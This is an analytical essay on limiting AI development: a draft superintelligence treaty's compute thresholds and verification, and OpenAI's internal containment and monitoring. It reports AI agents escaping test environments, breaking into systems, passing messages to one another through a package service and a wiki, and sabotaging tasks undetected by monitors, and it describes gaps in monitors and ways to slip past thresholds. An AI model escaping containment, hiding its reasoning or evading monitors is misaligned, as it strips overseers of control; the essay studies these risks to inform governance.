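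The draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead, and would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body would check compliance day to day. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

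The draft treaty combines limits on chips, training and research, so it would affect several of the ways an automated AI development service could fill a furniture company's order for a business agent, although it was not intended to stop such orders.

### Three thresholds for training

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. To get approval, a developer must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the training compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both agree in writing, and the run may use only methods from an approved list. The technical body can pause a run that produces worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, such as for self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

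The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with other proposed agreements, three of which also set a hard limit on training, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a lower number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods keep enabling small runs to produce more capable models. A compute threshold, unlike a cap based on perplexity, doesn't account for those better methods, so it needs a margin.

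Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ threshold, and developers had released the weights of many of them. An agreement could not stop people from running those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

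The articles contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could do twenty post-training runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each too small to need approval, for a total of 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the limit. The draft leaves many details to annexes, and one of them would have to close this gap.

### Registered clusters and what a small one can train

The thresholds are enforceable only if governments know where the chips are. The draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 has a threshold about 47 times higher. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to give two weeks' notice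 before moving them.

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. Training rarely uses more than half of that, so suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations. Sixteen chips then do

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Dividing 10²² by this rate gives a run of 1,562,500 seconds, or about 18 days. A run with ten times the training compute takes ten times as long.

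| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip | Time on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 181 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 5 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their maximum speed, and run at half that speed. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers saves time but isn't allowed any more operations.

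On either set of assumptions, the registration rule supports the ban on large training runs much better than it supports the limit on post-training. Few developers would wait two to five years for a model that would be out of date when finished, but many might wait two to six months to improve an existing one.

A developer could also link several small clusters. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated this and found that two clusters of 16 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, using about $1.6 million of hardware. Post-training is easier to distribute than pretraining.

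The draft treats chips that work together on one job as a single cluster, so the two sites would be breaking the rules, but they would be hard to detect. Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, and the draft sets the limit at 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. This would help against larger schemes. The cheapest arrangement Rahman found for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $31 million and uses chips with more memory, so each of its clusters would have to register. The two H100 clusters, however, would be exactly at the limit.

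### Why an agent needs so much less

Pretraining the opening section's example model, which has 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or almost 30 years on 16 chips. But a service that builds an agent by wrapping an existing model in new software does no training, so none of the thresholds applies.

Post-training the same model is also cheap, because it uses far less text. With a billion tokens of examples, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

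6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The 16 chips could do that in 26 hours. The customer could use nearly 17 billion tokens before needing approval.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute, since the model must first generate its attempts at running a simulated company. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the model produced 10 billion tokens of attempts and the service trained it on the best billion, this would take 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, or about a quarter of the amount that needs approval. At the same speed, the run would last under five days. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so it might actually take two or three weeks.

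Memory might be a tighter constraint than speed. Ordinary training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so this model would need 1.6 terabytes, more than an unregistered cluster may have. The service could avoid the problem by training only a small set of added parameters.

The draft would therefore do little to stop an order for a business agent. It would affect agents mainly indirectly, by largely freezing the models on which developers build them.

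### Checking what registered chips are running

Under Article VII, the technical body could use on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results matched. If an operator had falsified 1% of the declared segments, rerunning 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

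Inspectors could also make training impractical by limiting the speed of connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for users but could not train them efficiently. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices secure against a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop.

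These checks distinguish training from use better than they distinguish harmless use from dangerous use. Scher and colleagues accepted this limitation in 2025 because they did not think existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. When an automated AI development service writes training code or plans experiments, the chips are running a finished model, just as they are when it answers a question about cooking.

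### Article VIII and research done on request

A limit on training compute gradually stops working if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Article VIII would therefore restrict four kinds of research: much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, methods that spread training over many sites or evade the thresholds, advances in making AI chips, and designs for more powerful or efficient chips. A Research Controls division would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must stop. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general ability.

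The article defines prohibited research by its content, not by who does it, so a company could not avoid the ban by giving a forbidden experiment to an AI system, even though the article does not mention automated research services. Governments must not assist prohibited research either, whether by funding, procuring or hosting it or by providing controlled tools. National laws based on this clause could cover the customer who orders the research, the provider whose service carries it out and the cloud company that owns the chips, even if all three are in different countries.

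Article VIII would clearly cover an order for a cheaper way to train general-purpose models, but not one for a bookkeeping model trained with known methods. The order for an agent that runs any business is harder to classify, because running a business is an application but running *any* business takes general ability. If the service only wraps an existing model, it does not improve a training method, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting that leave the parameters unchanged. The commentary on Article VIII is broader and would include better algorithms for running models. The Research Controls division would have to decide, and it could later change its decision.

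Article IX would enforce these restrictions mainly by monitoring researchers. Officials would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, a manageable number. This approach is much less useful for AI research agents, because a company can start another thousand of them without hiring anyone.

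In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how to check research that AI systems carry out, and lists 28 possible mechanisms. Programs could screen the code of declared organisations, and classifiers could read the inputs and outputs of models on registered chips. Monitoring AI systems this closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people the same way.

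One of the more promising ideas is to review all training on registered clusters for unfamiliar methods. Researchers who had secretly found a better training method could not use it on a large cluster without revealing it, but they could still make a lot of progress on a small one. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number the draft lets anyone keep unregistered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually want more chips, but they could test many ideas first.

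### The capacities that governments could lose

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments that may not want a halt now could still enforce one if they later decided they needed it. They would need to find existing chips, track new ones and verify what all of them were running. They would also have to prevent research from making the thresholds obsolete, confirm that rivals were complying and be willing to punish violations.

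Barnett describes 15 ways to lose these capacities and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. These five are continued progress in algorithms, new approaches that need far less training compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can copy itself and keep running without people. Six more, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them, would be difficult to reverse. The remaining four are mostly political, such as governments refusing to admit inspectors, and a change of policy could undo them.

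The clearest evidence of speed comes from algorithms. Estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in just over four years at the slower rate, and in less than 14 months at the faster one. After that hundredfold reduction, a job that now takes five years on 16 chips would take 18 days and require no permission.

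That range is too wide for planning. Barnett gives no deadline, arguing that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return before passing it. This makes the case for acting early hard to test, since someone could make the same argument in any year. But the immediate recommendations are fairly modest and would not halt AI development. Governments would locate chips, require tamper-resistant location devices in new ones, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, make AI companies report capabilities and incidents, and start talks between the United States and China. They could also encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them.

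The creation of a dangerous model matters so much because even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Training puts copies on many chips, and developers save versions along the way. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments must also monitor how people use models.

This applies to models that could cause a catastrophe themselves or substantially help to build a successor that could. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and METR later attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. Whether such models already meet Barnett's definition is a matter of judgement, but a government that signed the draft today could not safely assume that they do not.

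### Detecting forbidden work or approving models

Barnett names two ways to control the use of dangerous models. A government could let chips run any model but look for forbidden work, including AI research. Or it could let chips run only models it had approved as safe.

Detection would work much like the classifier in Claude Fable 5, except that a law would require it on every registered chip. An automated AI development service could still fill ordinary orders. An international authority could also compare records from several providers to catch orders that customers had split among them. But people could still disguise forbidden work. According to Scher, it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the uses that companies already look for, but very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the classifier had checked everything. The authority's software would also read most of what people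 ask AI systems to do.

Approving models avoids the need to interpret each request, but officials would have to be sure that an approved model could not do forbidden research. No current test can establish the limit of a model's abilities, because further training or better instructions may bring out some that the test missed. The chips would also need a mechanism to verify which model they were running. Scher compares this to the software locks that publishers put on films and music, which people have often broken.

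For new models, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. If governments used the same conditions for their list of approved models, they would probably exclude most of today's coding models and the automated AI development services that depend on them. The list would then effectively ban these services, whereas detection would limit only what customers could ask them to do.

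Both options would have to cover much smaller clusters than the draft does. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered, and these have enough memory to run the largest open-weight models. Scher and colleagues mention that this limit might have to fall to eight chips, but a model with 100 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, fits on three.

### Hidden chips and blocked inspections

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, examined which parts of an agreement like this become unenforceable as smaller clusters start to matter. They think inspectors could keep control of known chips and governments could track new ones. Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of enforcement.

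Satellite images can usually reveal a site with 10,000 H100s because its cooling plant is large. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below it. This evidence comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But about a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. At the rate used above, 1,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

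Scher and colleagues reply that governments would not depend on satellites, since they could use sales records, electricity data and interviews, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This is a reasonable answer for a secret project with hundreds of staff, but not for two servers in a basement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing that nobody could govern without controlling all of it. This is overstated for frontier pretraining, which still needs conspicuous sites, but nearly right for building agents.

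Governments would also have trouble acting on their suspicions. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence services and on the threat of retaliation. Article XII allows any member to respond to a serious violation with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to carry out such threats. Successive leaders would have to share that conviction for decades, and even one who did might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

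Retaliation also has to come in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries, one of which starts six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Both keep buying chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. As this time shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to be sure of noticing a violation in time, until the agreement costs more than it is worth, which happens after about 19 months in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

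These figures come from a hypothetical scenario in which computing power doubles every six months. They are not a forecast, but they show why a pause meant to last decades would have to limit the number of chips. The draft therefore allows, but does not require, the Executive Council to cap annual chip production.

### Secret research and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but defend this ban as necessary because better algorithms would otherwise keep improving AI even under a limit on training compute. They expect legal restrictions to have a large effect, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would lengthen the slower estimate above from four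 years to about 42, and the faster one from 14 months to about 11 years, which would still give governments valuable time.

Progress would probably slow by less than this, because the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first. Automation is a more serious problem. A secret project used to need both chips and rare experts, who might refuse to join or might report it. With a capable research model, it needs mainly chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and is unsure whether governments could verify a research ban at all.

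A single discovery could also make the thresholds too high. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on its own reduced the training compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but keeping them lower beyond 30 days would require the Executive Council's agreement. Repeatedly lowering them would eventually extend the agreement to home computers, which Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor even if it were possible.

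A government that tracks researchers, reads their code and approves their publications can also use these powers to suppress its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

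### Countries that do not sign

An agreement that only the most cautious countries joined would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They expect the two governments to persuade most others to join through their influence, offers of security and access to chips, and sanctions where necessary.

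By default, members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, unless members decided to stop that too. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that these withdrawal terms are hard to enforce, and point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

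These measures could seriously delay a country that wanted to train a frontier model from scratch, but they would hardly affect a provider there that built business agents from models it already had. Article XII would not justify action against such a provider, because it permits force only against work aimed at superintelligence.

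## Monitoring of development inside the companies themselves

The draft treaty would restrict AI companies as well as their customers, but no government has adopted it. For now, a provider can use its best development system for work that it refuses to do for anyone else. For example, Claude Fable 5's block on frontier development does not apply to Anthropic's own researchers. Unless Congress passes something like the SAFE AI proposal for government evaluators, companies will keep designing and running most of the checks on what they build for their own use.

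OpenAI described its internal checks in detail in autumn 2026, after its agents had broken out of their test environments. OpenAI designed these checks mainly to catch AI systems that disobey people. Enforcing a development limit would also require catching people who order an obedient system to build something forbidden.

### From research to staff use to release

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents left messages for one another in a service for storing software packages and reached the internet through it.

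OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company tightened afterwards. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move.

During the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment. The model trains without a live internet connection, inside a restricted software environment on a virtual machine, and a network barrier surrounds the cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, which helps staff find weaknesses early.

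Letting staff use a model is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, its source code and the systems on which the company develops and runs AI. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can detect this. In one test, the model redoes recorded coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, across more than 54,000 of these tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

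Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from staff use. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

The people who make these decisions all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The reviews seem to have had some effect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

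### Written safety cases

A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to be full safety cases, but calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

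In a safety case for a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot do serious harm outside its test environment. Supporting claims might be that the network blocks outside connections, that monitors detect attempts to bypass the block, and that staff can stop the run in time. If each of these protections fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single fault, such as a stolen administrator password, disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the shared fault. A good safety case therefore has to show that the protections are independent.

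A company could use the same format for a development limit. It would also need to claim that it has permission to build the system it is training, and support this with evidence such as the original order, the training tasks and a signed approval.

### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September an agent practising search tasks found a gap in how the training environment handled DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain much of the delay. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October,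 while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take about 1,000 actions in the time the September incident lasted. OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, enough time for three or four actions. But a reviewer who is unsure what an agent is doing may still take hours to decide whether to give that order. OpenAI stops the work automatically in the clearest case, when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

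Control Room works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so a researcher cannot leave it out of a program by mistake. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier research models stop producing output. It might also help enforce a development limit, because OpenAI could make it block any job that lacked an approved purpose.

In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training, its second pause in two months, and moved resources towards safety after the July escape. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work when an AI system misbehaves, but they are no evidence that it would stop because of what the company was trying to build.

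### Disobedient systems and forbidden orders

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring intended to detect misalignment and unauthorised behavior by agents. The system has four automated layers: probes that read a model's activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People respond after these layers have run. This presumably saves computing power in the same way as Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

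In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so undetected by the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and the model broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

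All of this monitoring concerns whether an AI system is misbehaving. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier version of the monitoring system, from March, which defined misbehavior as actions that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI asks the company's agents to build an agent that can run any business. The agents write simulated companies, train a model in them and deliver it. A monitor that compares their actions with the engineer's intent has no reason to flag this, because they did what the engineer wanted. It would be more likely to flag them if they had secretly built a harmless accounting assistant instead.

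The monitor could catch the order if the company's compliance rules prohibited it. But an order for an unapproved general agent fits none of the dangers that OpenAI names. Its classifiers screen staff use, as they do public use, for help with hacking and biological weapons. After release, its investigators look for those two kinds of misuse, distillation, and misbehavior by the model itself.

In some ways, a company could detect a forbidden order more easily from its own engineers than from its customers. It knows who the engineer is, which projects belong together and how many chips they use, and it has the code and the training tasks. An obedient agent also has no reason of its own to hide what somebody asked it to build. An engineer working alone would have trouble keeping such a project secret for long.

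A project that senior managers wanted would be much harder to stop. If the chief executive can approve any project, no project they support is unauthorised. OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher is public company policy, so a monitor that found agents working on it would be right to ignore them. A development limit inside a company needs a written rule that binds the leadership and a reviewer they cannot easily dismiss.

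Outside assessors could help monitor development inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Assessors with this kind of access might also be able to examine what the company is building, but that would be a separate assignment that OpenAI would have to agree to.

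### Measuring what people have handed over

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for a company's gradual transfer of AI research to its own agents, and propose ways for governments to measure it. Their employer, Apollo Research, is one of OpenAI's assessors.

One measure is a scale of six automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI leads and people supervise. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL4. Anthropic puts more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and says that no measured part has reached AL5.

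Totals like these can hide how AI's work is distributed across projects. Suppose a company has 50 research projects of equal size and AI leads 26% of the work. AI might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in 13 projects and none in the other 37. In the second case, the company would already have 13 lines of research that people only supervise. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each type of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

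Another measure is to limit what agents may use without approval, including training runs, test suites and, above all, computing power. The limit has to cover groups of agents that can work together as well as single agents. Suppose each agent may use eight H100 chips for a day without approval. At the speed assumed for the treaty's thresholds, that is about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. A thousand agents that pooled their allowances could pretrain the opening section's 100-billion-parameter model in about 22 days. A single agent could do the post-training, which takes less computing power, in a little over two days. An allowance small enough to prevent an agent from post-training a business agent would probably also prevent a lot of ordinary research.

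Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or weakening oversight of agents. This measure comes closer to a development limit than their others, because a company could add "building a general agent" to the list. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

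A signature does not guarantee that a person made the decision. In one trial, researchers covertly assigned AI agents to favour a particular option, and people chose it 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing for this by slipping in deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers reject. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray displays.

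A company could use the same technique to test a development limit, by planting forbidden orders among the real ones. If it planted 40 and reviewers caught 36, it would estimate a 90% detection rate, though with so few tests the true rate could be between 77% and 96%. No company has published such a test on the people who review its agents' work, even for ordinary misbehavior.

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and human reviewers have time to read only about 50, or one in 2,000. Automated filters choose most of what the reviewers see. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reading 5,000 flags from a single incident would take years at the usual rate. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week.

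Companies also have a strong incentive to remove the remaining approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of its work sessions waiting for a person. Without that waiting, and with nothing else changed, the same work would take about a fifth of the time. As a company removes approvals, the delays from those that remain become more noticeable.

Measures of handoff show how much work people have delegated to AI systems, not what they have asked those systems to build. A company whose staff deliberately built a general agent and approved every step themselves would score very well on these measures. Some of the underlying records, particularly those showing who approved a training run and how much computing power it used, would still help an inspector looking for forbidden projects.

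### Company thresholds for AI research

The three leading American developers have each published a framework that sets capability levels at which stricter safeguards begin: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The 2025 versions all include AI's ability to do AI research.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What a company must do |
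|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | AI can do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely | AI can speed up progress dramatically, fitting about two years of it into one | Protect the weights better against theft, and make a written case that it has reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | AI fully automates research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | At the lower level, strengthen security; at the higher, halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
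| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | AI can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost | Strengthen security, and review a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

Google DeepMind's framework most clearly covers the use of a model inside the company, which is the easiest way around a release licence.

At least two companies are now at or near a threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached the lower of OpenAI's two levels in November, while the related GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under the 2025 wording, the threshold was a doubling, which is also METR's central estimate of the current acceleration.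 That estimate is very uncertain, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may depend on who does the calculation.

Crossing a threshold mainly leads to better security and more paperwork. Even reaching OpenAI's highest level need not stop development for long. Astra reached that level for hacking, and OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and more monitoring, then released it. These measures are a reasonable response to the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model, but they leave the company free to build whatever it likes with it. The thresholds for AI research mostly leave the company just as free.

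### What outsiders can check under state law

Three states have laws that let outsiders check some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public does not receive them.

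OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. The severe harms it addresses include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An engineer's order for an agent that would run a furniture company would almost certainly fall outside the framework, because the agent would not be circumventing oversight and the likely damage is too small.

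New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

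Until those audits begin, outsiders will depend largely on what a company writes about itself, what it reports after an incident and what employees reveal. An auditor might not finish the first annual review before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for its automated AI researcher.

An auditor can usually check only whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. If a framework requires human approval for every large training run, the auditor can ask to see the signed approvals. But if the framework does not limit what staff may ask agents to build, a company could pass the audit while building a general agent. Illinois could change this by requiring frameworks to include such a limit, and the state would not have to define the limit.

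Lawsuits might reveal more than routine reports. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. If the case continues, the state's lawyers could demand internal records that OpenAI would not otherwise publish. But because the complaint is about escapes, records of what staff told the agents to build might be only marginally relevant.

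### Unreported use, changed thresholds and selective disclosure

A company can do a lot of useful work with a model before describing it as deployed. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together for 88 hours while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and gives this as an example of how research can involve larger arrangements of agents than public products do. A similar team of agents could build another AI system while the model it ran on was still officially in the research stage. OpenAI's containment would make it harder for the agents to escape but would not restrict what staff asked them to make.

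Public documents are also a poor guide to models that stay inside the company. Developers publish system cards when they release a model, but the model behind most of the July break-in was never intended for release. The companies' claims about monitoring don't cover everything either. Anthropic's figures cover its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors "most" uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses that involve tools. Staff who wanted to avoid attention would look for platforms and uses that these claims leave out.

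A company can also evade a threshold by changing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updates as a common feature of company policies. Updates are sensible because the first thresholds were partly guesses, but a company about to cross a threshold has an obvious incentive to decide that it was set in the wrong place. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision its critics cite in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

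One remedy would be to require companies to report their results under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change. Companies could still adopt a better threshold, but outsiders could tell whether they had crossed the old one.

Selective disclosure is harder to prevent because each company chooses its own measures. Anthropic reports automation levels, while OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at each type of task, so nobody can directly compare how much the two have delegated. METR's assessment of Anthropic also had limits beyond the redactions. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that this part was dropped midway. They also cite a Fortune report that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its agents used a German wiki as a message board.

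OpenAI has since adopted a policy that lets any employee propose publishing an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company also says it looks for incidents without waiting for employees to report them. These measures should make misbehavior harder to conceal. But an agent that staff ordered and that works as intended is not a safety incident, so the company could leave it out of these reports without breaking the policy.

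## Openly downloadable models and how much delay a limit can buy

A provider can vet, refuse and monitor only the people who use its service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, so a customer whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses can build the agent with an open-weight model instead of deceiving either company. The effect of a development limit on the best closed models (those whose weights the provider keeps) therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail them.

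### One download, three limits gone

An open-weight model's files are on a public website, so the developer has no user accounts to refuse or close. Anyone who runs the model privately can also leave out the classifiers and activity logs.

Trained refusals come with the download, but further training can remove them. Erasing the underlying knowledge is not much more durable. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people may be able to restore erased abilities with fairly modest effort. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but users can supply it later. Limiting AI development this way would also mean leaving out a lot of ordinary programming, which is what many customers want the model for.

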